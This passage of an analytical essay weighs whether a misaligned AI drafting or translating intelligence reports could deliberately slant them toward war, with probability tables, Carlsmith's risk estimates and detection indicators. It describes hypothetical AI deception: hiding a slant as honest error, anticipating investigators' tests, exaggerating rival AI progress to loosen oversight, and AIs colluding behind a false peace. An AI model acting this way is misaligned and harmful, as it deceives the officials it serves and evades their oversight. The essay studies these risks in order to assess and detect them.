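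This argument applies mainly to wars between great powers. The United States fought in Vietnam, Iraq and Iran without an enemy bombing its power stations at home. A war abroad that stayed limited could bring urgency and bigger budgets at little physical risk to the system.

Wars also lead to inquiries, as Tonkin and Iraq did. An AI tool could be easier to investigate than a human linguist, because if the agency kept the model and its inputs, investigators could rerun an intercept, changing one detail at a time. To avoid detection, the system would have to anticipate these tests and produce a slant that still looked like an honest mistake.

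Being useful in a war also doesn't guarantee a model's place in government. The government moved to phase out Claude despite its role in operations against Iran. A war may end in defeat, or with a new government that distrusts the systems that advised the old one. To predict all this well enough to benefit from it, a system would have to forecast much better than the models that initially predicted rapid containment in the Iran war.

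### Quieter ways to reach the same end

An AI could get most of what it might gain from a war more safely by being useful. Carlsmith says that a misaligned system's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. The CIA, for example, started planning AI co-workers for its analysts without the pressure of a world war. A model whose hidden aim was to make people depend on it could write good reports and wait for analysts to rely on it more.

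If the AI gained from faster deployment, rivalry between states would serve it nearly as well as war. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported that current and former White House insiders worried more about losing the lead in AI to China than about AI escaping human control, and that this worry shaped the government's approach more than any other. To loosen oversight, such a system could therefore exaggerate China's progress in AI instead of the threat from its missiles. Analysts would find claims about AI progress harder to check than claims about missile launchers, which satellites can photograph.

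An AI that slants intelligence reports could contribute to a war even if it has no tendency to favour one. World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* compares today's AI race with the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914, which it calls a self-fulfilling cycle of escalation. If a slanted report on Chinese AI led Washington to speed up its own AI development, Beijing might do the same in reply, and each side would then have better evidence that the other was a threat.

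Some of the same reasoning could lead a system to favour peace. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) reports that some AI specialists have suggested a system in Washington or Beijing might conclude that the two countries are in more danger from failing to cooperate than from each other. That conclusion would be welcome if it were true and the system reported it openly, but dangerous if it led the system to hide evidence of preparations for an attack in order to keep things calm.

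The AI's motive for war is therefore probably the least plausible part of the scenario. An AI that benefits from urgency would gain more from a long crisis that stops short of war, because a war could destroy the data centres it runs on. But an AI that drafts reports can't control how a crisis develops, and the other side's leaders might decide to end it with an attack.

### What happens when the conditions are multiplied

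Multiplying the chances of the six conditions gives the chance that all of them hold, as long as each chance already takes the other conditions into account. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance of each condition | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| 30% | About 0.07% |
| 50% | About 1.6% |
| 70% | About 12% |

Someone who thinks each condition is somewhat unlikely gets a combined probability of less than one in a thousand, while someone who thinks each is fairly likely gets about one in eight. Their estimates for each condition differ by a factor of just over two, but their results differ by a factor of about 160. Reasonable people can therefore disagree slightly about every condition and reach very different views of the danger.

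The calculation is also wrong if the conditions are linked and the inputs don't account for that. A system capable enough to hide an aim is probably also good at inferring who reads its output, keeping its slant consistent and getting past checks. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that future systems are this capable, and that each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding if they are and a 10 percent chance if they aren't. Each condition considered alone would then have a 30 percent chance of holding, but the chance that all six hold would be about 13 percent, not the 0.07 percent that comes from treating them as independent.

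Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. A system that understands its situation well enough to know that the president reads its drafts may also understand that a war could destroy the factories that make its chips. Greater capability would then make several of the conditions more likely but a motive for war less likely.

There may also be several routes to war, and the six conditions describe only one. A single mistranslated order in a crisis might be enough, without a consistent slant. A system could play down an enemy's preparations until the enemy attacked. It could mislead the rival government instead, or spread false reports through the press. If five independent routes each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one did would be about 5 percent.

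Carlsmith faced these problems when he estimated a broader risk, that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines this as a catastrophe that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. He estimated the probability of each premise by assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
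| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **About 5%** |

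In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. His low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and he admitted his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

His 2021 figures give a probability of about 14 percent if the calculation stops at the premise about $1 trillion of damage. That threshold is closer to the scale of a steered war, since a large war could easily do that much damage. But the 14 percent covers every kind of harmful power-seeking, from theft to sabotage, and steering a state into war would be only part of it. The risk of a steered war could still exceed 14 percent, because a system could slant reports without being as capable as his first premise requires.

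Carlsmith warns that estimates of this kind can be too low for three reasons. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the final estimate with each added premise. And the conclusion could come true by a route that the premises leave out. But he also points out that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong, which would make the estimate too high.

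Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject such figures more completely in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has neither similar past events nor a precise model, so the numbers are personal judgments that often vary by orders of magnitude. The probabilities given to the six conditions are judgments of this kind. Multiplying them is still useful for finding out which condition two people disagree about, but the resulting percentage shouldn't decide an agency's budget.

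### Where published writers stand

Few writers discuss an AI that provokes a war on purpose. The best-known works on misaligned AI are about whether it could take control of the world or end humanity, and works on military AI are mostly about accidents and misjudgments.

Among the general works, Carlsmith comes closest to describing this scenario, but stirring up conflict is only one item in his long list of things an AI might do. He also doubts that a system seeking power would necessarily get it. He thinks people would probably detect many attempts and respond with recalls, new laws or international agreements.

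Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They thought causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, they judged, some people would probably survive. That offers some reassurance about extinction but none about war, because a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction.

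*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, has one ending in which the AI race continues and another in which it slows. In the race ending, American and Chinese systems secretly agree to cooperate against humans, and the two governments then sign what looks to them like a peace agreement. The misaligned systems gain more from this false peace than they would from a war. The group says it wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. One scenario is weak evidence about what real systems would do, but it does show that people who take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously could describe how it might unfold without a war.

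The AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes three American companies within a month of one another in AI development. Such competition could make it harder for AI to steer a state consistently toward war. If one company's model translated the intercepts and another's drafted the reports, their hidden aims might conflict. But both models might push toward a crisis if each stood to gain from one.

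Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with important decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem that defenders can address by looking inside a model, using other AI to examine it and adding safeguards around it.

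Their argument is strong for a system that takes instructions too literally, because an agency would notice the problem within days. It is weaker for a translation tool that is accurate for three years and then slants one intercept in a crisis, because those three years would earn the agency's trust. More importantly, their essay excludes military AI, which they call an area of concern, so it can't be cited as a judgment that this scenario is implausible.

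AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that governments can set a risk aside because it is speculative, or rely on controlling AI systems without making sure the systems have the right aims. Another critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already out of date or soon will be. Both abilities would help a system trying to steer a leader. The experiment in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters supports the critics on persuasion, at least for attitudes to policy.

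Writers on military AI describe similar results with different causes. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warns that a model may generate a false assessment of an adversary's intentions, or recommend coercion with unwarranted confidence. It proposes tests for bias toward escalation and a US–China channel for AI incidents. The book chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Marine Corps University Press article, goes further and imagines a "phantasmal war" in which AI more capable than humans destroys the bonds that hold a society together. This scenario is closer to AI as a weapon than to a tool that slants the reports it gives its own government.

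Specialists may have written little about this scenario because most of them find it far-fetched. It may also be that few people study both hidden aims in AI and intelligence agencies. The AI's weak motive for steering a state toward war supports the first explanation, but the gap in the literature by itself supports neither.

### Error, flattery or a hidden aim?

Ordinary error is the most likely of the three ways in which AI could distort a war decision, because it requires neither intent nor knowledge of the reader. A mistake only has to concern something important, get past the checks and reach a leader who is open to influence. Human mistakes met these conditions in the Gulf of Tonkin, and current models still mistranslate ambiguous passages and overstate uncertain findings. An agency that processes millions of messages will almost certainly send its analysts some serious mistakes, though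 few will reach a president when they could change his mind.

Sycophantic slant is the next most plausible. It also requires the tool to have some information about what the reader thinks, but drafting tools often will. Researchers have measured sycophancy in many models, so it would be surprising if none of the tools used in government had it.

Strategic slant requires all six conditions, or another route with its own demanding conditions. The public evidence doesn't justify putting the probability of deliberate steering toward war in the next few years as high as 20 percent, where ODNI's "unlikely" range begins. A more exact figure would be guesswork. The order of the three is fairly secure for today's systems, but the gap could narrow if agencies give AI tools longer memories, more information about their readers and less supervision.

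| Outcome | What would make it look more likely | What would make it look less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Audits find serious mistakes in both directions in urgent messages; agencies employ fewer linguists | Regular comparison with recordings finds few mistakes; reports show both meanings of doubtful words |
| Sycophantic slant | A tool's assessment changes when only the reader's stated views change; agencies add profiles of officials to their requests | Assessments stay the same for different readers; agencies keep officials' views out of requests |
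| Strategic slant | A tool leans the same way for every reader, more strongly when a decision depends on it and less when it could recognise a test; researchers find a lasting aim that nobody planted | Methods that reliably uncover planted aims find none in the models agencies use; models repeatedly pass up realistic, unannounced chances to slant a report for their own benefit |

Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early misbehaviour by AI systems too weak to do great harm, such as lying, breaking out of a contained environment or getting into computers without permission. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were warning shots by that definition. They should make it seem somewhat more likely that an AI would have an unintended aim, but they are little evidence of whether a war would serve that aim.

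A lack of warning shots would be harder to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, so incidents could become rarer even if the systems' aims had not improved. A year without incidents would be more reassuring if, during that year, testers had found aims that colleagues had secretly planted in other models.

A suspicious result should usually move an agency only part of the way towards concluding that its AI is misaligned. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its drafting tool has a hidden aim that favours war, then finds that the tool describes threats more strongly when the request mentions the president. If that behaviour is ten times as likely with such an aim as without one, the agency's estimate should rise to about 9 percent. The tool may instead have learned that people write more dramatically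 for important readers. But a 9 percent chance is enough to justify taking the tool off the president's reports while somebody investigates the cause.
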